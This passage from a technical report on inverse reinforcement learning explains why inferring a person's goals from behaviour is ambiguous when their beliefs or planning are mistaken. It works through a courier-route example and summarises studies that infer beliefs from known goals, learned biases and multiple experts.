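|---|---|---|---|
| The true pair | Favours the better road, believing 0.9 | Delivery +10, detour −2 | Detour |
| Fully rational | Favours the better road, knowing the true odds | Delivery +10, detour −6 | Shortcut |
| Fully anti-rational | Favours the worse road, knowing the true odds | Delivery −10, detour +6 | Detour |
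| The true pair, reversed | Favours the worse road, believing 0.9 | Delivery −10, detour +2 | Shortcut |
| No goal | Takes the shortcut on 73% of trips, whatever he wants | Nothing | Either |

The anti-rational driver wants the medicine to go missing but is bad at making that happen. A learner that adopted his reward would take the right road here only because it had to take one of the roads, and it would leave the medicine at home if it could.

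Any compatible pair has to reproduce the observed policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The odd, degenerate pairs are simple because their programs are close to that minimum. For the driver with no goal, the program is the policy plus a line that sets the reward to zero. In another pair, the reward is one point for whatever the policy would do, and the planner always takes the action with the most points.

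The true pair, by contrast, has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of the effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The two offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, and concede that program length depends on the programming language and that someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest.

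The conjecture is the weakest step. The true pair is complicated, but that doesn't show that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and it comes from brains that presumably contain something like goals and biases. The shortest program for the behaviour may therefore generate it from the true pair, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true one. The argument might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, since a physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that this history happens. Few people accept that conclusion.

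This objection does not rule out the reversed pair. It differs from the true pair by two minus signs, which add almost no complexity in any reasonable language, so a preference for simplicity can favour the true pair only slightly. In physics, two minus signs that cancel would be harmless, because physicists use the whole theory to make predictions. The learner, however, uses the reward without the planner, so the signs no longer cancel.

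Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out degenerate pairs. An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann shows that such pairs remain near the minimum even when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring only the reward to be simple selects the driver with no goal, while requiring only the planner to be simple selects the planner that always takes the action with the most points. A degenerate pair can also satisfy a requirement that planner and reward be about equally complex, by using one trick in half of the states and another in the rest.

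### Suppose that people plan sensibly

Few couriers choose the worse road on purpose, so it is natural to assume that people plan sensibly given what they believe about the environment, though those beliefs may be wrong. In the clinic run, this means the driver is soft-optimal with temperature 1 and can hold any belief q.

This assumption rules out the anti-rational driver and the reversed pair. It also rules out the driver with no goal, because a soft-optimal driver who wanted nothing would take each road half the time. If the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10, the only remaining possibilities are on the line, where the detour penalty is between 1 and 11, so the learner can at least be sure that the driver dislikes the detour.

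If the learner doesn't know what a delivery is worth, even the sign of the reward becomes uncertain again. A saboteur might lose 10 if the medicine arrives, enjoy the detour by 2, and believe that the shortcut is open 70% of the time. He prefers the shortcut because he thinks it has a 30% chance of failing. It is worth −7 to him and the detour −8, so his log-odds of taking the shortcut are +1. His reward is the exact opposite of Driver One's, but he plans just as sensibly and makes the same choices.

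Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. A player holds a full house that her opponent, Bob, can beat only with two particular cards, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is sensible in either case, given what she believes.

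Inference can work if the learner considers fewer planners. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, simulated agents walked around a grid looking for a place to eat. The learner considered only six planners, which differed in whether the agent gave in to nearby temptations, whether it foresaw this, and whether it knew which restaurants were open. The learner inferred the agents' preferences fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann find this unsurprising, since the list contained no anti-rational planner, and they point out that some ambiguity remained. One result was that the agent either chose very noisily or gave in to temptation without foreseeing it. An agent with only weak preferences between restaurants can also look noisy.

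Researchers can also restrict how a planner changes over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person is getting better, rather than already nearly optimal. In one version, the person's average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. In another, the person converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This assumption could help on the clinic run if Driver One learnt from the closures, because he would take the shortcut less and less, while a driver who knew the odds and hated the detour would keep taking it as often as before.

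### How a wrong model becomes confident

The line of beliefs and costs at least makes the ambiguity visible. A learner that assumes q = 0.5 from the start gets a single detour cost instead, and after 1,000 of Driver One's trips the standard error on that mistaken estimate is only about 0.07.

Steinhardt and Evans describe several such errors in a post about using IRL to learn human values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also work through a case in which the learner has a wrong model of how a person plans.

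Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her total reward by 1, and finishing adds a reward R that falls very slightly with each day of delay. An optimal agent would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice discounts the future hyperbolically, so she always prefers to do the work tomorrow, and she finishes on the last possible day.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's choices. One assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random error. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than avoiding the work. When she finally did the task, it attributed the whole sequence to a high level of random error, and its estimate of R went back to roughly where it had started, so nine days of observations had provided almost no information about how much she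 cared. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

Allowing for random error did not help the first learner, because Alice's delays were systematic. The second learner did better because its list of possible biases included hers. If her bias had been one that nobody had thought of, the second learner would have done no better than the first.

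Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour may not help either. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors elsewhere would put it behind. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that finer details of how the person works might reveal the goal, but they note that models which capture a real mechanism have sometimes predicted worse than crude ones, as when researchers built grammatical structure into language models.

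### What could settle the question?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs a *normative assumption*, meaning one that favours one planner–reward pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Observations of the policy cannot supply it, because both pairs predict the same observations. Even a plain claim about what Driver One believes would count as normative under this definition, although the term suggests ethics.

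Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative", gets as far as "N, O, A", swears, blushes and looks at the floor. Almost anyone would infer that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. That inference assumes that embarrassment is evidence about what people want. Without that assumption, the blushing is just more behaviour, which any reward can explain if it is paired with a suitable planner.

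The simplest outside evidence is what people report. If Driver One tells the learner that the shortcut is open nine times in ten, the learner can infer a detour cost of 2. Even a rough answer would do, since any belief above 0.6 leads to the right road. But people "sometimes lie or mislead", as the essay *Normative assumptions* observes. A driver who is ashamed of hating the detour might claim the shortcut hardly ever closes. Honest reports can be unreliable too. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people partly overlook their own biases, and that the order of questions in a survey can change the values they report. Relying too heavily on such signals is also risky, because a system that treats regret as bad in itself might try to stop people from expressing it.

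Situations where the goal is already known provide another kind of evidence. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. It is reasonable to assume a server wants to win the game, so where they choose to serve reveals what they believe about their chances. The study also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on many tasks with known rewards and learning to predict rewards directly from behaviour.

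Suppose an escort clears the detour on the clinic run for a week, so that it takes no extra time or fuel. If Driver One has no other objection to the detour, his log-odds of taking the shortcut fall to 9 − 10 = −1, and he takes it on 27% of trips. A driver with the same goal who knew the true odds would take it on fewer than 1%. The learner can infer the mistaken belief from this difference only if it is right about the goal. Consider a second driver, who knows the true odds but subtracts 6 from the value of the detour, 2 for time and fuel and 4 for fear of a narrow bridge. With the escort, the shortcut is worth 5 to this driver and the detour 6, so he also takes the shortcut on 27% of trips. The two drivers take the shortcut equally often with or without the escort.

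*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner and the reward together from simulated people. Shah explained in an interview with Filan that training the network only to match behaviour produced rewards that were close to arbitrary, and an agent that pursued them earned about zero on average. The researchers then tried two extra assumptions. In one version the learner knew the rewards for half of the tasks, and in the other it started from a nearly optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

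Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network reduced performance by far more than this improved it. Better networks may have reduced that loss since 2019, but they can't remove the need for an extra assumption, because that need comes from the ambiguity between mistaken beliefs and unusual goals.

Known goals help only if people plan in the same way on the tasks with unknown goals. Shah conceded to Filan that he could not formally define planning "in the same way", since a single planner can always contain a separate instruction for every environment. The experiment relied on neural networks tending to learn simple functions. So simplicity helps once another assumption has ruled out the reversed and degenerate pairs.

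Shared human psychology is a third source. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. A learner could adopt the same assumptions, for example by treating well-documented biases as errors rather than preferences. But people agree only partially. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

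Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances, but most people would hesitate to say that he values it because of what they know about addiction. One proposal is to rely on the choices people make after taking time to think, consulting experts or trying out the options. Steinhardt and Evans think it is hard to turn this into an algorithm that is both practical and safe.

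Telling a mistaken belief from an unusual goal would be easier with the drivers. The learner could show Driver One the record of closures and see what he does next. If the detour lowers his reward by 2 and he believes the record, he will take the shortcut on only about 5% of trips. If the detour lowers his reward by 6, he already knew the odds and will still take the shortcut on 73% of trips.

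## How can a learner estimate what an expert believed?

A learner can show Driver One the record of closures only if the driver is available, and often the learner has only a log of old trips. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) showed how to infer beliefs from such a log, provided the learner already knows the goals of some of the trips. They assume the expert plans almost perfectly but is mistaken about how the world works, so a driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for a dry road.

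### Working backwards from a known goal

Logged outcomes reflect only the true environment, so Reddy and colleagues use the expert's actions to estimate what the expert believed. They look for an environment in which those actions would have made sense.

They start with several training tasks whose rewards r₁, r₂ and so on the learner knows. The learner searches for a single believed environment T̂ that applies to all of them, together with a table of values Qᵢ for each task. The values have to make the observed actions likely under the soft-optimal rule, and they also have to satisfy

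Qᵢ(s,a) = rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) Vᵢ(s')

for every state and action, where Vᵢ is the smoothed maximum of Qᵢ. This is the *soft Bellman constraint*. Without it, the learner could choose any values that fit the actions and would find out nothing about beliefs. With it, the values have to follow from the reward and the belief, and since the learner knows the reward, only the belief can move. The learner then turns to a task with an unknown reward and runs ordinary IRL there, using T̂ in place of the true environment.

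In the clinic run, one training task is enough to estimate a driver's belief, q. In the week with the escort, Driver One's log-odds of taking the shortcut are −1. If he has no other objection to the detour, then 10q − 10 = −1, so q = 0.9. On an ordinary run his log-odds are +1, which with q = 0.9 gives a detour penalty of 2, which is correct.

This works only if Driver One believes the same thing in both weeks and the learner has the right temperature. A wrong temperature now causes errors because the known reward fixes the scale. If Driver One's temperature were 2 and the learner assumed 1, the learner would infer a belief of 0.95 and a detour cost of 1. Another training task with a different known detour cost would reveal the mistake.

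In practice the learner satisfies the constraint only approximately. It adds the squared violations, multiplied by a constant, to the quantity it minimises, and when states are continuous it measures the violations only at randomly sampled points. A NIPS reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) thought it would be more honest to describe this as two competing objectives, because the violations may never reach zero.

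### Why one task is usually too few

The expert's belief is a single number at the junction, but it consists of 360 numbers in the task with ten states and four actions. Each training task supplies only 30, so the learner needs at least twelve tasks to determine the belief.

With too few tasks, the learner can attribute an absurd belief to the expert. Suppose someone crosses a grid towards one target. Reddy and colleagues point out that the person's behaviour can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target from anywhere. Taken literally, this belief would give a soft-optimal person no reason to prefer any action, so the version that fits is that only the buttons the person presses lead to the target. The belief makes the person's behaviour look excellent, but it is useless for working out what they want elsewhere. A few more targets rule it out, because if someone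 presses "left" on the way to two different squares, "left" cannot lead directly to both.

The learner can also keep the belief close to the truth from the outset. In one version, it assumes that people mix up the effects of real actions but don't invent new effects:

T̂(s'|s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,b) f(b|s,a), summed over all actions b

Here f(b|s,a) is how much weight someone taking action a gives to the result of action b. Driver One's belief fits this form, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. He plans as though the shortcut behaved like the detour 80% of the time. The belief of a driver who thought the shortcut was open less than half the time would not fit, because neither road fails more than half the time.

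Reddy and colleagues tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated users whose controls they had scrambled. A user might press "left" expecting to go left and go down instead. Any of the 49 squares could be the target, so there were up to 49 training tasks, each with 1,000 demonstrations. The learner estimated the users' beliefs more accurately with more tasks. Restricting the estimate to beliefs that only mix up the real actions helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had inconsistent effects when it varied from square to square.

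They then gave the learner demonstrations with an unknown reward. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users knew what the buttons did, inferred rewards that were useless for planning. When the same algorithm used the estimated beliefs, it recovered accurate rewards. In another simulation, users steered a sliding object as if it had no inertia, so they kept overshooting. With eight physical parameters unknown, the learner correctly identified that belief.

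### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Simulated users have false beliefs because they are programmed to. To test whether people have them too, Reddy and colleagues recruited twelve players for Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, each of which served as a training task. The learner was given the place where each player was supposed to land and had to infer what physics the player assumed.

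The researchers tried 100 random settings of the seven parameters that govern the game's physics and found that game speed mattered far more than the other six. The players' actions made the most sense for a game slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, so this fits the researchers' impression that players underestimated gravity and hit the ground too hard.

The researchers used this estimate to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thrusters would take it there under the real physics. Each player played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, in varying order. They landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the help. If the help made no difference, gaps this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies.

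| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |

In the first two rows, players without help mostly agreed that the craft followed their button presses, but not that it did what they intended. When the program helped, it often overrode what they pressed, and they felt more in control as a result.

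Still, a player who knew exactly how fast the craft falls but couldn't keep up might play much like one who believed the game was slow. Players managed 18 actions per minute without help and 84 with it. A NIPS referee who raised this kind of worry also noted that the method cannot handle beliefs that change, and people who crash repeatedly presumably learn something. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The difference may not matter much for reward inference, as long as the person plans with the same simple version on the next task.

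The study also did not infer rewards. The players' goals were already known, so the success of the help shows only that the estimated belief was good enough to guide it. Another referee had suggested asking players to hover instead of land, which would have given the learner a new goal to infer. Hong and colleagues later inferred goals in an experiment with the same game.

### Learning the reward and the belief together

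Known goals are expensive, so it is tempting to do without them. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had already set out a version of the problem in which the learner starts with no reward and no transition model of any kind. It has to estimate the reward r, the believed environment T̂ and the true environment T from the same demonstrations, by maximising the sum over all observed steps of

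log π(a|s) + log T(s'|s,a)

The policy π depends on the reward and the belief T̂, and the second term depends only on the true environment T. Nothing in the sum connects T̂ with T, so the learner can choose any point on the line of beliefs and costs from the previous section.

Herman and colleagues avoided that difficulty in their experiments by assuming that the expert's beliefs were true, so the expert's choices were evidence about the terrain. Their simulated expert crossed a landscape taken from satellite images, where a step went as intended 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest. If the expert kept going around a forest, the learner could infer something about the forest even if no one ever entered it. The method needed many fewer demonstrations than two standard ones, and its results carried over better to a new landscape. These results are useful for learning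 from sparse data, but the experiments did not test experts with mistaken beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues adapted the method to experts with false beliefs and compared it with their own on the scrambled grid. The adapted method did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which they attribute to the impossibility argument. Their learner was trained on tasks with known goals, so the gap is probably a fair indication of how much knowing those goals helps. They also report that their algorithm could in principle learn beliefs without known rewards, but that this usually proved too difficult.

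Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the known goals with an assumption about how well the expert understands the environment. They show that the learner needs such an assumption because it can swap the belief T̂ for any other and offset the change with a matching belief error in the reward, leaving the expert's values and actions unchanged.

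To choose among the explanations, their learner maximises the average over the data of

log π(a|s) + κ log T̂(s'|s,a)

The first term measures how well the reward and belief account for the expert's actions, and the second measures how well the belief predicts what happened next. κ sets how accurate the learner assumes the expert's belief to be. (Wei and colleagues call it λ, but this report uses λ for the temperature.) When κ is near zero, the learner can attribute almost any belief to the expert, while a large κ restricts it to beliefs that are nearly correct.

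This method assumes that people are as well informed as their behaviour allows, and on the clinic run it gives the wrong answer for any positive κ. Every belief q between 0 and 1 has a detour cost that fits Driver One's choices perfectly, so the first term cannot distinguish between them. The second term therefore determines the estimate, which is q = 0.5, the true rate, with a detour cost of 6. The value of κ matters only when the learner also limits the reward. If the learner knew that the detour cost was at most 4, it would estimate q = 0.7 with a small κ and a value closer to 0.5 with a large one. Both estimates are still below Driver One's actual belief.

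Wei and colleagues mainly wanted a different benefit, which is that the learner becomes cautious when κ is large. The objective then reduces to the reward that the expert's recorded behaviour collects, minus the expected reward of the learner's policy in the environment T̂. Raising this difference means adjusting T̂ as well as the reward. T̂ has to match the data where there are any, but elsewhere it can change freely, and the difference grows if T̂ lowers the policy's expected reward. So the learner becomes pessimistic about anything the expert never tried, and stays close to what the expert did. Other methods need a specially designed penalty to get the same caution.

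They also bound how far the learner's performance J can be from the expert's, when both act in the true environment:

|J(learner) − J(expert)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max √(2δ) / (1 − γ)²

ε measures how badly the learner's policy predicts the expert's actions, δ measures how far T̂ is from the truth in the situations the expert encountered, and C measures how much more often the learner gets into any situation than the expert does. R_max is the largest reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The bound is about how closely the learner matches the expert, so a learner that matched Driver One perfectly would still lose 2.19 per trip, as he does.

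On a five-by-five grid, the expert's only goal was the top right corner. The learner's reward, scaled to sum to 1 over the grid, should have been 1 in that corner, but it was 0.21 with κ = 0.001, 0.43 with κ = 0.5 and 0.41 with κ = 10. The learner with κ = 0.001 also came to believe in diagonal moves that the grid does not allow, mostly towards the goal, which is a milder form of the absurd belief from the one-target grid.

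The larger tests used three simulated walking and running robots, each with three sets of background data and ten expert demonstrations. Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the competing methods in six of these nine cases, came very close to the best in two, and clearly lost in one, where the background data covered little of what the expert did. In these tests, they weighted the accuracy of the belief 100 times as heavily as the expert's choices when updating T̂. This weighting was sensible because the experts were good at the task. Wei and colleagues leave the right weighting for biased human experts to future work.

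### A list of human failings

Another approach is to list the mistakes people commonly make and let the learner work out which apply. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this early on, in the restaurant experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. The learner starts by treating all combinations of tastes, beliefs and failings within fixed limits as equally likely, then gives more probability to those most likely to produce the path it saw.

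In one case, someone takes a longer route to a vegetarian café. They may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because they know they would give in. Or they may have wanted noodles from a shop on the longer route, not knowing it was closed. The learner keeps both explanations, and what it infers about the person's taste for noodles depends on what they believed. If they were confident that the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles a lot, but if they knew it was closed, their route gives no evidence about whether they like noodles.

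Evans and colleagues compared the learner with people because there is no true answer to check its explanations against. They asked 71 people to explain such paths, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the learner scored highest. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation. In a separate experiment, 50 people saw someone end up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought the same. A learner without temptation among its possible explanations concluded that the person preferred doughnuts.

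The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so it is not clearly different from an even split. The people and the learner are alike here mostly in being uncertain. Even close agreement with human judges would be a weak test, as Evans and colleagues recognise when they call for alternatives. The method also depends on its list of possible failings including the one the expert actually has.

The neural networks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* did not need such a list, only known rewards for some tasks or a nearly optimal starting point. The detailed results include an overconfident simulated expert, much like Driver One, who overestimates the probability of a move's most likely outcome. The table shows the reward that the learner earned using what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

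| Expert | Network that assumes an optimal expert | Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert | Network that learns from known rewards | Network that learns from a near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve experts | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Overconfident, no random error | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Overconfident, with random error | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

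The exact planner outperforms the networks when the experts make no random errors, an advantage the paper emphasises. When the experts do make random errors, the planner does very badly for most of them, and its average falls below that of both networks that learn.

For the overconfident expert, learning did not clearly beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. A network that assumed optimality did about as well as the best learning network when the expert made no random errors, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality came close when the expert did make them. But each assumption did worse in the other case, in one instance far worse, while the learning network that started near optimal did well in both and required less advance knowledge of the expert. Its performance depended mostly on that starting point, since the average without it was 2.6.

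### When a mistaken expert reveals more

An expert's false belief, treated so far as an obstacle, can also help the learner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found, contrary to their expectation, that a learner that knows an expert's bias exactly can often infer more from that expert than from a perfectly rational one.

Suppose a learner knows that the detour cost is between 0 and 4 and that the driver makes no random errors. A driver with true beliefs takes the shortcut only if the cost is above 5, so he always takes the detour and the learner finds out nothing more about the cost. A driver who believes q = 0.9 takes the shortcut if the cost is above 1, so the learner can infer from his choice whether the cost is above 1.

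Random errors weaken the effect but don't remove it. For a soft-optimal driver at temperature 1 who takes the shortcut with probability p, the information that one trip provides about the detour cost is p(1 − p). This is 0.197 for Driver One and 0.045 for the driver with true beliefs. If the learner knows what Driver One believes, it needs less than a quarter as many trips from him as from the other driver to estimate the detour cost equally precisely. His false belief makes the two roads look nearly equal to him, so the detour cost has more influence on his choice.

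Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behaviour carries no information about the reward while some biased way of planning reveals it completely, and that in others a Boltzmann-rational expert reveals it completely. These proofs show only that such tasks exist, and the first relies on a bias constructed for the purpose. Similarly, for ordinary one-off choices, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that a person's preferences are easier to identify when the facts of the decision are more uncertain, and that this uncertainty can make exact identification possible even if the person decides suboptimally.

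In a broader test, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of bias in 20 random tasks with 64 possible rewards each. With enough data, every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses made the expert more informative than a rational one at some strength of the bias. The two most informative biases were both false beliefs about the environment. One was optimism, and the other was a distorted sense of how predictable the results of actions are, set so that the possible outcomes seemed almost equally likely.

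One driving simulator experiment varied how many steps ahead the simulated driver planned. There were four possible rewards, so a learner with no evidence would have a log loss of 1.39, where lower is better. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four rewards, and the learner's loss after watching them was 1.38. The loss fell to 0.69 when the drivers planned only three steps ahead. Among these short-sighted drivers, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

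However, the learner has to know the bias. When it treated biased experts as merely noisy, it could end up with a worse estimate than if it had ignored their behaviour. Approximate knowledge was often enough to avoid this. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed noise, and so did one that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But Chan and colleagues say the learner needs a precise model to gain more from a biased expert than from a rational one. They also suggest training people to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, which might work for a robot's instructor, who can agree to adopt a known bias.

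### When the expert knew more than the learner

Sometimes the learner is misinformed, not the expert. Suppose a radio bulletin tells a driver each morning whether the shortcut is open, but the log does not include the bulletin. The driver has the usual reward and temperature 1. On open days the shortcut is worth 10 and the detour 8, so he takes the shortcut 88% of the time. On closed days he almost never does. Over many trips he takes the shortcut 44% of the time. A learner that knows only the average odds attributes the effect of the bulletin to a dislike of the detour, and infers a detour penalty of 4.8 instead of 2.

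Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study hospital records, where doctors presumably often act on information that the records omit. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, a learner may conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

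The method estimates how much the learner would have to be missing for the experts' choices to look nearly optimal, without trying to recover the missing facts. The learner first uses ordinary IRL to fit one reward to all the records and holds that reward fixed. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient, or for each journey in a navigation task, keeping the adjustments as small as possible while still accounting for the actions. The estimate is the average size of these adjustments.

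Benac and colleagues first tried this on simulated journeys in which hidden information determined whether the expert turned left or right. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact governed one turn, 1.1 when it governed two, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts. In a cancer simulator, the adjustments grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

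They then used intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure, with 14 clinical measurements and the time.

| What the learner could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and uninformative measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Everything in the records | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

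The rise to about 90% is less impressive than it looks because the method fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatment. More interestingly, the last column shows that useful measurements reduce the adjustment by more than half while useless ones hardly change it, as we would expect if the adjustment reflects missing information. With everything in the records included, the adjustment is still 5.63, which may reflect what the doctors could see at the bedside.

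It may instead stand for the doctors' mistakes. The method assumes that the experts were nearly optimal and attributes whatever the shared reward cannot explain to missing information. With Driver One, it would mistake his random switching between the roads for a response to something missing from the log. His false belief is the same on every trip, so the method would wrongly include it in the shared reward as a detour cost of 6.

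## Can several experts with different beliefs reveal more than one?

Driver One's trips and Driver Two's trips each fit a line of possible combinations of belief and detour cost. But if the learner knows what each driver believes, their trips together reveal both the detour cost and the value of a delivery.

A driver who believes that the shortcut is open with probability q has log-odds of qG − (G − c) of taking it. Driver One has q = 0.9 and log-odds of +1, and Driver Two has q = 0.7 and log-odds of −1, which gives

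−0.1G + c = 1

−0.3G + c = −1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2G = 2, so G = 10 and c = 2, which are the true values. With one driver, the learner had to know one of these numbers to infer the other.

The difference in belief works like an experiment because the drivers want the same things and use the same road, so only their beliefs can explain why they choose differently. Every ten percentage points of extra confidence in the shortcut raise the log-odds by 1, so a delivery is worth 10 to them. A driver who simply preferred some roads would choose the same way whatever he believed about closures. The learner learns more here because the drivers are wrong. If both had known the true odds, both would have had log-odds of −3, and the learner would have had the same equation twice.

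One driver can also be enough if his belief changes. Once Driver One sees and believes the record of closures, his trips give a second equation, −0.5G + c = −3, and the solution is again G = 10 and c = 2.

### When the learner gets the beliefs wrong

Suppose the learner assumes that both drivers know the true odds. Its equations are then −0.5G + c = 1 and −0.5G + c = −1, which no values of G and c can satisfy together. The learner can conclude that one of its assumptions is false, though not which one. The drivers might, for instance, have different goals. A second expert can therefore reveal that a model is wrong, which a single expert cannot do because even a wrong model of one expert always fits perfectly.

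A learner that ignores the contradiction and fits one reward to all the trips infers a detour cost between the separate estimates of 6 and 4. If each driver supplies the same number of trips, half of all trips take the shortcut. With G = 10 known, the learner infers a detour cost of 5, which makes the two roads look equally good. The errors in the separate estimates don't cancel, because both drivers are too optimistic.

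The errors would cancel if two pessimists joined, with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.1. The pessimists' log-odds are −5 and −7, so the average over all four drivers is −3, which gives the correct cost of 2. This works only if the learner averages the log-odds. If it pools the trips instead, it finds that drivers took the shortcut on 25% of them and infers a cost of 3.9.

More drivers don't help if they all share a false belief that the learner doesn't know about. If every driver uses the same outdated map and believes q = 0.9, they all have log-odds of +1. A learner that assumes the drivers know the true odds never finds a contradiction, and with G = 10 it becomes increasingly confident in a detour cost of 6.

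A partly shared error can also go unnoticed. Suppose the learner thinks the drivers believe 0.7 and 0.5, when they believe 0.9 and 0.7. Its equations are −0.3G + c = 1 and −0.5G + c = −1, so it infers G = 10 and c = 4. The value of a delivery is right because it depends only on the difference between the beliefs, but the detour cost should be 2. It is too high because the learner misses some of the optimism that the drivers share. If the learner underestimated the beliefs of a hundred more drivers by the same 0.2, their choices would also fit a cost of 4.

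### The general condition

The same subtraction works in larger tasks. Take two experts with the same reward and temperature. Expert i plans with the transition model Tᵢ and the discount factor γᵢ, and has the value function vᵢ. The single-expert formula gives the reward as

r(s,a) = λ log πᵢ(a|s) + vᵢ(s) − γᵢ Σ Tᵢ(s'|s,a) vᵢ(s')

Since the reward is the same for both experts, the two right-hand sides must be equal, which means that

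[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The only unknowns here are v₁ and v₂. Each pair of state and action gives one equation, and each state has two unknowns, so the task with ten states and four actions has 40 equations and 20 unknowns. Once the learner has v₁, it can substitute v₁ into the formula to get the reward.

The equations can never fully determine the reward, because adding a constant k to it raises v₁ by k/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by k/(1 − γ₂) in every state without changing either expert's behavior. The *rank* of the system, the number of independent constraints it places on the unknowns, is therefore at most 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is exactly 2|S| − 1. If the rank is lower, v₁ and v₂ can change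 in some other way that still satisfies the equations but alters the reward by more than a constant.

Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition, but it is hard to check because it refers to all possible pairs of value functions, whereas computing a rank is routine. The rank also depends only on the transition models and discount factors, so a learner can check whether two experts would be enough before observing either. A third expert adds 40 equations and ten unknowns in the ten-state task, and the required rank becomes 3|S| − 1.

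In that task two experts need a rank of only 19, and the learner has 40 equations, leaving 21 conditions as checks. Cao and colleagues prove that either no reward fits both experts or exactly one does, up to a constant. If the learner is wrong about the experts' beliefs, some of these checks will usually fail. They all pass if the error distorts every expert's reward in the same way, as with the drivers who were all 0.2 more optimistic than the learner thought.

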